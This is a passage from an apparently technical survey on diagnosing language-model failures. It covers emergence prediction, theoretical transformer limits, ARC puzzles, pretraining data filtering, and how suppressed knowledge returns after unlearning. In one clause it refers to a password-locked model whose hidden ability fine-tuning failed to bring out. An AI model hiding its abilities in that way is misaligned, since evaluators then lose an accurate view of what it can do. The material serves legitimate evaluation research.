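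They measured scale by pretraining loss. Versions of OpenLLaMA with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters did about equally well on the tasks whenever their losses were equal, both before and after fine-tuning. On these tasks, a smaller model trained for longer could match a larger one, so the number of parameters seemed to matter mainly through its effect on loss. Lourie and colleagues cite later work that found a similar link between loss and ability, provided the models train on the same data.

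The method has three steps:

1. Take versions of the 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tune each on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount of data m, find the loss e(m) below which accuracy starts to rise. Snell and colleagues fitted these points with e(m) = k · (log m)^q + s, where k, q and s are constants.
3. Extend this curve down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. The result is the predicted starting point without fine-tuning.

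They then checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss. They also left out the best of the small models to measure how far ahead the method could predict. On MMLU, it succeeded with up to 4.3 times less computation than the first successful model had needed. The figure was 3.9 on GSM8K, but only 1.9 on a test of common sense and 2.3 on a test of grammatical judgement.

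A margin of 0.1 nats is fairly generous. With the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, which come from a different collection of text, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters at a trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.06 nats. Many predictions were closer than the margin required, but on GSM8K one attempt failed between two that succeeded. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even Llama 2 70B solved only 0.16%. They predicted that success would begin at around 325 billion parameters if Meta kept the same data, but they could not check this.

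They did not know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that pretraining would eventually have caused, in which case the small models have the capacity but not yet the skill. Or it might bring out abilities that the small models already had but did not show. Either could produce the same shift in the starting point, so an accurate prediction does not show which explanation is right.

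Later researchers have tried similar predictions for software agents. *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B for SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, and reports that the small models' results can indicate how larger ones will do. Many base models cannot issue a correctly formatted tool command, so *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tests them using records of successful work by trained agents. Across ten models, the resulting rankings agreed closely with the models' SWE-bench scores after full training. These rankings help a developer choose a model to train, but they do not predict the scale at which a skill will appear.

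### Hints instead of fine-tuning

The newest approach leaves the weights alone and makes the test easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden. In another version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token. Models that scored near zero without help improved smoothly as the hints grew. Leaving aside the minimum and maximum scores, their law is

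accuracy = σ(a · log C + b · H + c)

where C is training computation, H is the amount of help, a, b and c are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Small models' scores at different levels of help reveal the shape of the curve. Setting H to zero then gives a prediction for a large model without help.

The main test used Delphi, a family of models trained with the same recipe but twelve different amounts of computation. The law, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several families and tests, using hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

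The Delphi prediction extrapolates much further than that of Snell and colleagues, but it depends on more favourable conditions. It needed worked solutions, a suitable stronger model that divides text into the same tokens, and several training runs at most sizes. With one run per size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Delphi was also the only family in the study designed for such comparisons.

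A successful prediction indicates that the small models' near-zero scores were part of the same trend as the large model's success, which is evidence against an architectural limit on the task. It does not show whether parameters or data were responsible, because C combines them. It also does not show what would happen if developers added more mathematics to the training text.

A failure to improve with hints is weaker evidence, because the model may be unable to use them. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% on GSM8K even when the prompt contained the full solution except for the final answer. The largest Delphi model scored above 12% without any hints.

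## Architectural limits in theory and in trained models

Experiments can only try some settings of a model's weights, so repeated failure never proves that no setting would work. A mathematical proof can cover every setting. Theorists have such proofs for transformers, but only for simplified versions of the architecture, and trained models often fail at tasks that the proofs don't rule out.

### How much work fits in one pass

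A transformer processes its input in layers. In each layer, every position first collects information from other positions through attention, then does its own calculation. All positions do this at the same time, but each layer needs the results of the one before it. A model with 32 layers can therefore carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes a token, however long the prompt is.

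An impossibility result applies this limit to a task, stating that no transformer of a given kind with a fixed number of layers solves the task for inputs of every length. It does not give the length at which a particular model will fail. For any single length, a large enough model could store all the answers in a table.

The standard example is parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The string 1011 contains three, so its parity is 1. To classify such tasks, theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are layered networks of simple gates. Two classes of tasks matter most here:

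- AC⁰ contains the tasks that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length.
- TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough.

Miklós Ajtai and, independently, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that parity is not in AC⁰. The main idea is to fix most of the input bits at random. An OR gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 1, and its output then no longer depends on its other inputs. A shallow circuit therefore simplifies to something trivial, but the parity still depends on every bit that remains free.

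Threshold gates make parity easy. Let Tₖ be 1 if the string has at least k ones, and 0 otherwise. Then

parity = T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + …

For 1011, the first three thresholds are 1 and the fourth is 0, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

Which class applies to transformers depends on how one models attention. If each attention head can attend to only one position ("hard" attention), transformers stay within AC⁰, so they cannot compute parity at every input length. Real attention takes a weighted average over many positions. Transformers with this kind of attention stay within TC⁰ if their numerical precision grows slowly with input length, so this limit does not rule out parity. It probably does rule out some other tasks, such as finding the final order of five objects after a long list of shuffles, but this depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

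A different kind of theory concerns what training can find. The average sensitivity of a task is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over random inputs:

sensitivity(f) = average over x of the number of positions i where f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has a sensitivity of 101 on a string of 101 bits. Majority, which is whether at least half the bits are ones, has an average sensitivity of only about 8, because a single flip changes the answer only when the count is nearly tied. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function, small changes to its weights also change its output a lot. Weights that compute the function well exist, but they are isolated, so training can easily miss them.

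A chain of thought lifts the single-pass limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. To find the parity of 1011, a model could write the parity so far after each bit (1, 1, 0, 1), so that each step needs only the previous result and one new bit. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that a transformer with enough such steps can carry out any computation. Later theorists worked out how much a model must write for particular problems.

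### Seven theories and 19 tasks

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories with actual training results. Each theory classifies a task as easy or hard for a transformer to do in a single pass. The 19 tasks included parity and majority, looking up an item by its position, adding binary numbers, checking nested brackets, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Where a theory had no published result for a task, the researchers derived one.

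They ran three kinds of test:

- **Same length.** They trained small transformers with four layers (about three million parameters) on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, using between 2⁸ and 2¹⁶ examples, which is 256 to 65,536. There were five runs for each combination. A task counted as easy if at least one run at size 256 reached 90% accuracy, after a correction for guessing.
- **Longer inputs.** They trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. For each task they tried three model sizes and nine ways of telling the model where each token is.
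- **Pretrained models.** They gave five commercial and open models, including GPT-5, a description of the task and three solved examples, with reasoning turned off.

The table shows how many predictions matched the results. Some theories or tests do not apply to every task.

| Theory | Simplified picture of a transformer | Tasks predicted easy | Correct, same length | Correct, longer inputs | Correct, pretrained models |
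|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head looks at one earlier position | 8 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Each head looks at one position anywhere | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | Heads average over many positions | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Heads only count earlier positions that meet a condition | 7 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
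| MPC | Computers exchange short messages in rounds, with unlimited work in between | 17 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | Only a little information passes from earlier to later text | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Training misses highly sensitive functions | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

Predictions of "hard" were much more reliable than predictions of "easy". Across all seven theories, the same-length tests confirmed 34 of 40 "hard" predictions (85%) but only 47 of 83 "easy" ones (57%). Part of this difference is because most of the tasks were hard, so always predicting "hard" would have been right 57% of the time, and always predicting "easy" 43%. Both kinds of prediction beat these baselines, "hard" by 28 points and "easy" by 14.

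Calling a task "easy" for an architecture is a weaker claim than calling it "hard". Sometimes "easy" means that a theorist has built a solution by hand, though training may never find it. For a theory like TC⁰, it means only that the theory does not rule the task out.

The six wrong "hard" predictions came from theories whose models of attention leave out something that real transformers do. Three theories assume hard attention, which cannot count, so they classified majority as hard. Small transformers nevertheless learned it and applied it to inputs eight times longer than any in training. C-RASP can count but cannot look things up by content, so it wrongly predicted that two kinds of lookup are hard.

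With reasoning off, the pretrained models reliably solved only two tasks, checking whether every bit is 1 and checking whether a list of connections contains a given one. None reached 90% on the majority of 128 bits. Since a transformer with a few million parameters can learn majority, their failure is weak evidence of an architectural limit. Their training text may include little practice at counting bits in one pass, or the text format may make counting awkward. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at the same length, but not binary addition or nested brackets. It failed some of the addition problems because it ran out of tokens.

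### Parity fails on its own training data

Parity is the clearest case where theory correctly predicts a failure but gives the wrong reason for it. Several theories classify parity as hard because their simplified transformers cannot express it. The small transformers did fail to learn it, but they failed even on eight-bit strings, which are far too short for a limit on depth to matter.

There are only 256 such strings. A training set of 65,536 examples contains each one about 256 times, and the model made eight passes through it, so it saw each string about 2,000 times. Its accuracy on the training examples was 49.7% to 59.1% across the five runs, little better than chance. A model with three million parameters can easily store 256 one-bit answers. Theorists have also shown that transformers with averaging attention can compute parity at any length.

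Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is training, as Hahn and Rofin had argued. All the runs used the same learning rate and a fairly short schedule of 2,048 steps, so different training settings might well succeed. Success would strengthen their conclusion by proving that the architecture can represent a solution.

In a nested-bracket task from the same experiments, the model reads a string of brackets of a single type and must predict after each one which symbols could legally follow. The standard small transformer learned this only for strings of up to 64 pairs. Of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding tried on longer inputs, only one worked, and in only one of its five runs. The model from that run had trained on at most 32 pairs and was accurate at every size tested up to 256. Someone who had tried only the other 26 combinations could easily have reported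 a limit of the architecture.

### Comparing training error with test error

These results support diagnosing failures by adding training data and tracking the error on both the training examples and new ones. In the three-part error split, a high training error points to approximation or optimization error, and a gap between training and test error points to estimation error.

| Training error | Error on new examples | Most likely cause | Example |
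|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Stays high | Learnability failure or missing capacity | Parity |
| Low | Falls as data grows | Too little exposure | Looking up two or three bits and combining them |
| Low | Stays high | The model has memorised the answers or learned too narrow a rule | A shortcut in a challenge dataset |
| Low | Low at trained lengths, high at longer ones | The solution depends on the length | Nested brackets with most position encodings |

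When training error stays high, a tester can separate learnability from capacity by keeping the architecture and changing the training. In one of the 19 tasks, the model reads a list of connections in a network and must say whether a particular one is on it. Small transformers failed when they received only the final answer as feedback. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled every connection as a match or not. With these changes, the models solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%. This rules out missing capacity, but it does not show whether the extra labels or the new position of the question made the difference, because both changed together.

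The rule has several exceptions. A large model can memorise a small dataset even when the answers are random, so a low training error means little until the dataset is too big to memorise easily. Training error can also rise with more data simply because the model sees each example fewer times. In these experiments, every run had the same number of steps, which meant 2,048 passes over 256 examples but only eight passes over 65,536. (This does not explain the parity result, where the same 256 strings kept recurring.)

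A high training error can also come from missing background knowledge, as Xue and colleagues found with medical questions. A model with a low training error but a high test error can sometimes improve without more data. In some experiments, models memorised their training examples and began to generalise only after much more training on the same examples, a phenomenon known as "grokking".

Grades based on the best run can also mislead. Parity of two or three hidden bits in a longer string counted as easy, as all seven theories predict, but at each size of 64 and above, at most one of 25 runs succeeded. A developer who trained a single model would almost certainly have seen it fail.

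### Multiplication has a solution that training misses

Long multiplication shows the same pattern as parity, and researchers have examined the internals of a model that does it successfully. Bai and colleagues found that a two-layer transformer failed even on its training problems after standard training, although the same architecture can solve them.

To see what the model has to compute, number the digits from the right, starting at 0. Write aᵢ and bⱼ for the digits of the two factors, cₖ for a digit of the product and rₖ for the carry. Then

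sₖ = sum of all aᵢ · bⱼ with i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10, rounded down

For 12 × 34, s₀ is 2 · 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8 with nothing to carry. Next, s₁ is 2 · 3 + 1 · 4 = 10, which gives a digit of 0 and a carry of 1. Then s₂ is 1 · 3 = 3, and adding the carry gives 4, so the product is 408. With four-digit factors, a digit in the middle of the product depends on ten or more of the 16 digit pairs, some of them only through carries.

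In the successful model, each attention head in the first layer attends to one pair of digits and stores information about their product at the current position. The second layer collects the stored products needed to compute the next digit. Two layers are enough because the model spreads the work over many positions. In the failed model, changing one digit of a factor did not affect the middle digits of the answer as it should. Almost all of the model's remaining training error came from those digits, but its predictions of them did not improve.

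Theory does not rule out a solution for longer numbers either. Multiplying numbers of any length is in TC⁰, though not in AC⁰. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* argues that the difficulty comes from how the problem is laid out and processed. Its 321-parameter automaton works on a grid in which each cell starts with the product of one bit from each factor. Partial sums move diagonally into the first column, and carries move along that column one cell at a time. The automaton takes about as many steps as the numbers have bits, for example 4,106 steps for 4,096-bit numbers.

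This is more help than a language model gets, because the grid already contains every partial product, leaving only addition, and the number of steps grows with the input. But five other models in the same paper, including transformers, got the same grid and could also repeat their steps. All five learned the single step perfectly in training, then failed completely on larger grids. The transformers probably failed because their attention weights depend on the size of the grid, so a pattern that works on a small grid fails on a large one. More examples of the same small sizes would probably not fix that.

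### Canon layers and the data needed to learn

Two later parts of the *Physics of Language Models* series, both by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu alone, compare architectures while holding the training data constant. In the 2025 paper, Allen-Zhu writes that failures in complex reasoning "typically stem from deficiencies in training data, not architectural limitations". For example, Llama-3 70B gets 452,352 + 547,647 wrong, although the sum involves no carrying. Training text often lacks problems of intermediate difficulty, so it may include one-step and three-step problems but few two-step ones. The paper offers this explanation as background and does not test it on real training text.

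Its experiments remove the problem by training small models on unlimited artificial examples at every level of difficulty, so any remaining differences must come from the architecture or from how easily it learns. In one task, the model reads the links of a chain in random order and must name the item several steps after a given one, without writing out the steps in between. Transformers could follow two to four times as many steps as linear models, which compress everything they read into a fixed-size memory. The linear models, however, stored about 40% more facts.

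The paper also introduces Canon layers, which give each token a direct view of its neighbours. If hₜ is the list of numbers representing token t, a Canon layer adds to it a weighted sum of the current token's numbers and those of the three tokens before:

w₀ · hₜ + w₁ · hₜ₋₁ + w₂ · hₜ₋₂ + w₃ · hₜ₋₃

The weights are learned separately for each number in the list. This small change let transformers follow chains two to four times as long.

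Allen-Zhu (2026) then tested the idea at a more realistic scale, with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on one or two trillion tokens. Canon layers added at most 0.15% to a transformer's parameters and raised its MMLU score by 1.3 to 2.9 points. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the ordinary model's final score. The Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of Canon layers. But the Canon version averaged higher on 13 benchmarks in all eight matched pairs of runs, and even the worst Canon run beat the best ordinary run of the same size and training length.

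A saving of this kind blurs the line between missing data and architecture, because how much data a model needs depends on its architecture. An ordinary transformer that falls short after 700 billion tokens has seen too little data, but the same amount would have been enough for a slightly different transformer. Random variation hid this difference in earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. When two architectures score the same in a small experiment, the experiment may be too noisy to tell them apart.

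Two tests of these models are especially useful for diagnosis. In one, the prompt gives five people's birth years in five sentences and asks for one of them. Every model answered almost perfectly when the prompt included no other text. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the transformers stayed at 99.5% or above, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73.3%.

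The architecture clearly matters here, since the linear models were trained on the same text as the transformers and did as well on ordinary benchmarks. Their fixed memory could hold far more than five names and years, so a shortage of memory doesn't explain the failure. Allen-Zhu concludes that linear models learn this skill more slowly, and does not rule out that longer training or better data would close the gap.

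The other test adds one step. The prompt lists three people's birth years and states that each of three more people was born in the same year as one of them. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing scores 33.3%. Nearly every model scored within five percentage points of that, and even the largest transformers reached only about 50%.

These scores most likely reflect a lack of suitable examples in the 8-billion-parameter models' training data, as in the grammar injection experiments, rather than an architectural limit on two-step reasoning. Transformers with Canon layers and fewer than 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at following artificial chains when their training included such problems. Adding two-step problems to the larger models' pretraining text, as Allen-Zhu recommends, would test this explanation directly.

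This seems to conflict with a result from the seven-theory study, whose small transformers also had to follow chains. Each hop meant finding the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moving to the symbol after it. In the string d c b d a b, one hop from the final b leads to d, and two hops lead to c. The models learned one hop at every length and two hops only for strings of eight symbols, and they never learned three hops.

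The difference may lie in the training. Altabaa and colleagues trained each model on a single number of hops, with at most 65,536 examples. Allen-Zhu used a plentiful mix of short and long chains, so a model could learn one step before it needed two. If this is right, the Altabaa models fail at two-hop problems because they weren't also trained on easier ones, not because four layers are too few. Nobody has yet tested this by running both training methods on the same task.

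### Are ARC puzzles a limit of transformers?

Researchers have also claimed architectural limits for reasoning tasks where no theorem proves such limits. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few input grids with their correct outputs, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Ingram and Merritt (2025), in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, attribute transformers' failures on ARC to "a fundamental architectural misalignment". They sorted 400 kinds of puzzle into nine categories and rated how well each should suit a transformer. They fine-tuned a transformer with 1.7 million parameters separately on 302 kinds, with 400 examples of each. On 210 of those kinds, the model got more than 80% of the cells right but fewer than 10% of the complete grids. They interpret this to mean that the model had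 mastered local patterns but could not combine them.

Simple arithmetic predicts much the same result. If a model gets each cell right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 100 cells of a grid right only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per cell, it will do so 37% of the time. In many ARC puzzles, most cells also stay the same, so a model can reach high cell accuracy just by copying the input. Partial learning can therefore be expected to produce high cell accuracy and low grid accuracy, whatever its cause.

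Ingram and Merritt have stronger evidence from an earlier study, ViTARC, which trained a separate vision transformer on each of the 400 kinds of puzzle, with up to a million examples each. The average success rate was 51.9% on the puzzles they consider least suitable for transformers and 77.7% on those they consider most suitable. On one puzzle about packing shapes into a space, the model scored 0% despite training on a million examples. Ingram and Merritt call this definitive evidence that the ceiling is architectural.

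After a million examples, a lack of similar training data is an unlikely explanation. But the parity models also failed after ample data, on a task that their architecture can represent, so a score of zero is equally consistent with a learnability failure. The averages are also evidence against a general limit, since transformers solved over half of the examples in the categories that supposedly suit them least. Those puzzles may also be harder for any architecture. Showing that transformers are the problem would require a different architecture that does better after the same training.

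Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) give further reasons for caution in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*. In more than 1,000 runs on ARC-style puzzles, they fine-tuned three pretrained models with different designs: Qwen3-1.7B, which reads and writes in one stream of text; T5Gemma, which has a separate component for reading the input; and a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The table gives the percentage of grids each model got exactly right under different conditions.

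| Comparison | Condition | Qwen3-1.7B | Mixture of experts | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on large grids | After training on small grids | 24.3 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| | After training on large grids | 65.0 | 42.4 | 33.9 |
| Form of the answer | Write the grid | 44.3 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| | Write a program that produces the grid | 52.3 | 59.0 | 16.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | One | 36.7 | 20.1 | 43.6 |
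| | Four | 51.9 | 30.6 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning method | All weights | 53.9 | 32.6 | 21.1 |
| | Small adapter | 54.4 | 32.8 | 10.8 |

The ranking of the three designs depends on the conditions. T5Gemma is the best with one example in the prompt and the worst with four. The mixture-of-experts model trails Qwen3 when it writes the grid but leads when it writes a program. Researchers who each ran only one of these comparisons could confidently reach quite different conclusions about architecture.

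Nishat and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion. Their three models also differ in pretraining data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), context length, number of parameters and the software that ran them, so any of these could explain the differences in results. Learning rate also had a large effect, and the best value differed from model to model. The failures on large grids came largely from the training data, since the same models did far better on large grids after training on them.

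These problems apply to Ingram and Merritt's method because they also fine-tuned through small adapters, which halved T5Gemma's score but made no difference to the other two models. The problems do not refute their claim, since their model and training set-up were different. Three more results for the shape-packing puzzle would make the claim easier to judge: the model's accuracy on its own training examples, its accuracy when training includes the intermediate grids, and the accuracy of a non-transformer trained on the same million examples. If the transformer succeeded after training on intermediate grids and still produced the final grid in one pass, its architecture would not be what had limited its accuracy.

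## Models trained with a subject left out

When a commercial model fails a test, nobody can check a diagnosis of the failure, because the true cause is unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by causing the failure themselves. They remove a subject from the training text and train one model on what is left, then train a second model with the same architecture and size on the full text. If the second model learns the subject, the first had enough capacity and failed because it lacked the data, and a good diagnostic test should show this.

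### A 6.9-billion-parameter model and its twin

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left hazardous biology out of the training data. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter deleted every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, or between 8% and 9.5% of the documents. A weaker version used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the last phase of training, and deleted only 5% of the documents in that phase. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

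The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 harmless multiple-choice questions that cover knowledge related to biological risks. Many of the questions can be answered without knowing the subject, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had three other models answer from the options alone and removed the 405 questions that all three got right. In another version, they hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. The table shows percentage accuracy, and random guessing would score 25%.

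| Training text | All questions | Give-away questions removed | Options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The filtered models beat guessing by about half as much as the matching unfiltered model did when the give-away questions were removed, but by almost nothing when the answer options were hidden. Some of their lead in the first test probably came from comparing the options or from general biology knowledge, since the filter left much ordinary biology in the training data.

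The filter might also have removed exam-style text, leaving the filtered models with less training on that format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on the same set of almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at just under ten. Giving older and newer models equal practice had nearly closed the gaps between them on MMLU, so the gap that remained here is good evidence of missing knowledge.

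Tests that added material to the prompt also pointed to missing data. With 16 solved questions in the prompt, the filtered models still did worse than their unfiltered twin. For an open-book test, the researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so this shows that the filtered models could read and use the missing facts, but not that they could do difficult work with them.

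### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gave a more misleading result. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on the kind of text they had removed, making two passes through 24,453 scientific papers, totaling 305 million tokens. The papers included some of the sources for WMDP-Bio's questions. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one afterward.

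Without the twin for comparison, this result would look like missing capacity, because the fine-tuning run used about 80,000 distinct passages, 80 times as many as the largest inoculation runs. But the same architecture had learned the subject in ordinary pretraining. A broad gap in knowledge can therefore remain after a fine-tuning run that most testers would consider large.

One plausible reason is that a subject consists of thousands of separate facts, and training included each paper only twice. The models trained on invented biographies needed hundreds of exposures to store facts well.

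The run was also small, at 0.055% of the models' pretraining tokens, as Marosi and Antal (2026) point out in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They tried a much larger run on a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text contained only 3% of the usual material on Rust, a programming language. At first, 18% of its attempts at short Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. They then continued training on the full text, adding up to 13% of the tokens the model had already seen. The filtered model's rate rose to 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model, which had also continued training.

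Marosi and Antal also let 7-billion-parameter models read the names of countries' capitals without training them to predict those names. When the researchers added that training late in pretraining, the models reached the target accuracy with 1–2% of the tokens that a new model needed. When they added it much earlier, the models never reached the target. A run can therefore fail because the model's general training has not progressed far enough.

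As a control, they also taught one model a shuffled list that gave each country the wrong capital. The false list was only slightly harder than the true one for a new model to learn, but the partly trained model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn the false list as the true one. The rest of the text had evidently prepared the model for the true capitals, not just made it quicker at learning lists. Testers could add the same control to other fine-tuning runs on facts.

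### Suppressed knowledge returns after unrelated training

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues applied an unlearning method called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains small adapters to scramble the model's internal response to text on the forbidden subject while leaving its response to other text unchanged.

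The circuit-broken model scored lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions, with or without solved examples, although it was the only one that had learned the subject. It also did badly on the open-book test, even though the test supplied the answer. Someone relying on these ordinary tests would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked both the knowledge and the ability to use it.

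Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that the researchers chose as unrelated material, revealed a difference between the two kinds of model. The circuit-broken model's score on hazardous biology rose quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not change. If WikiText had taught the missing facts, the filtered models would have improved too, so the circuit-broken model must have kept the knowledge in its weights.

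Other unlearning methods have the same weakness. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on general web text restored two unlearned models' biology scores to about their original level, usually within 100 steps. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines why in a small network whose stored rules researchers can read from its weights. After they erased one rule, fine-tuning on other rules moved the weights almost straight back towards their earlier values.

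However, "unrelated" is a matter of degree. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, uses fine-tuning text that does not contain the answers but varies in how close it is to the erased subject. All of it brought back some knowledge, and closer text brought back more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares an unlearned model with one retrained without the content. Ideally, the retrained model should not recover that content from harmless text. Without such a comparison, a tester can't be sure that the text didn't teach the answers.

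Marosi and Antal made this comparison with chess models. Some models had no training on replies to check. Others learned to reply to check, and the researchers then erased the skill by training them to predict those replies badly. They measured how much probability a model gave to legal replies compared with moves that left the king in danger. After 12 steps of training on other chess moves, the legal share in the erased models had risen to 81–91%. In the models that had never learned the skill, it changed by less than three percentage points. When the researchers then trained both groups on replies to check, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as the erased models, even from the same starting level.

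The difference was less clear for grammar. In 300-million-parameter models trained on web text, erasing subject-verb agreement never reduced the skill to the level of models that hadn't been directly trained on it. The models without direct training needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens to learn the skill as the models that had it erased.

If knowledge returns after unrelated training, that is therefore strong evidence that the model had it all along, provided a twin trained on filtered data does not improve as well. Failure to return is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because even fine-tuning on the task itself did not bring out the almost intact ability hidden by the tougher password lock described earlier.

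### Measuring the gap in training compute

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, expressed the size of the gap left by missing text as an effective-compute slowdown. They removed medical text from a collection of educational web pages and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter deleted whole documents. Another replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model did not learn to predict.

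They calculated the slowdown in four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on medical papers against training compute, with both axes logarithmic.
2. Measure the loss of a filtered model on the same papers. Call its training compute C_f.
3. Find the compute C_b at which the unfiltered curve reaches that loss.
4. Divide C_f by C_b.

For the largest models, document filtering caused about a 30-fold slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with about a thirtieth of the compute. Token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. The document filter left more medical text to learn from because medical words are widely scattered. About 77% of the documents contained at least one, but the filter flagged only 18% as medical.

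Such large factors can come from modest differences in loss. Suppose the unfiltered loss falls as L = k · C^(−α), where k and α are constants. If a filtered model trained with the same compute has loss L_f,

slowdown = (L_f / L)^(1/α)

With α = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, a loss 19% above the twin's gives a slowdown of about 30 times, and a loss 56% above it gives about 7,000 times. The larger figure is less certain. If training tokens rise in proportion to parameters, as is usual in such studies, the 1.8-billion-parameter model used only about 900 times as much compute as the 61-million-parameter one. A slowdown of 7,000 times therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model below that size range, so the estimate relies on extrapolating the curve.

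The gap widened with scale because the filtered models' loss on medical text fell more slowly as compute grew. If that loss falls as C^(−β), with β smaller than α, the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − β/α). For example, if β is half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times larger.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same widening in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters when cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code were removed from the training data. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which they can learn just as well from other text. Larger models have already learned those features, so more of their further improvement comes from learning the subject itself.

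The chess models fit this explanation. Marosi and Antal estimated how much of the left-out skill a model picks up from the rest of its training. By their formula, a model without direct training initially had about 13% of a fully trained model's odds of giving a legal reply, and this fell to about 1.4% as general prediction improved. The percentage depended on how well the model predicted chess moves overall, with no further trend by size, so larger models had wider gaps because their general training had made them better at predicting moves.

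### A large slowdown can be quick to undo

A slowdown of 7,000 compares losses at the end of pretraining, so a model may not need 7,000 times as much training to catch up. A little training can remove part of a high loss. A model that is never trained to predict certain tokens learns to give them almost no probability, even where it could easily infer that they belong. In one of Marosi and Antal's experiments, a model of chemical formulas had no training on the digits that close a ring of atoms, and gave the correct digit a probability of 0.04%. Two training steps after they restored these digits, the probability was 36%.

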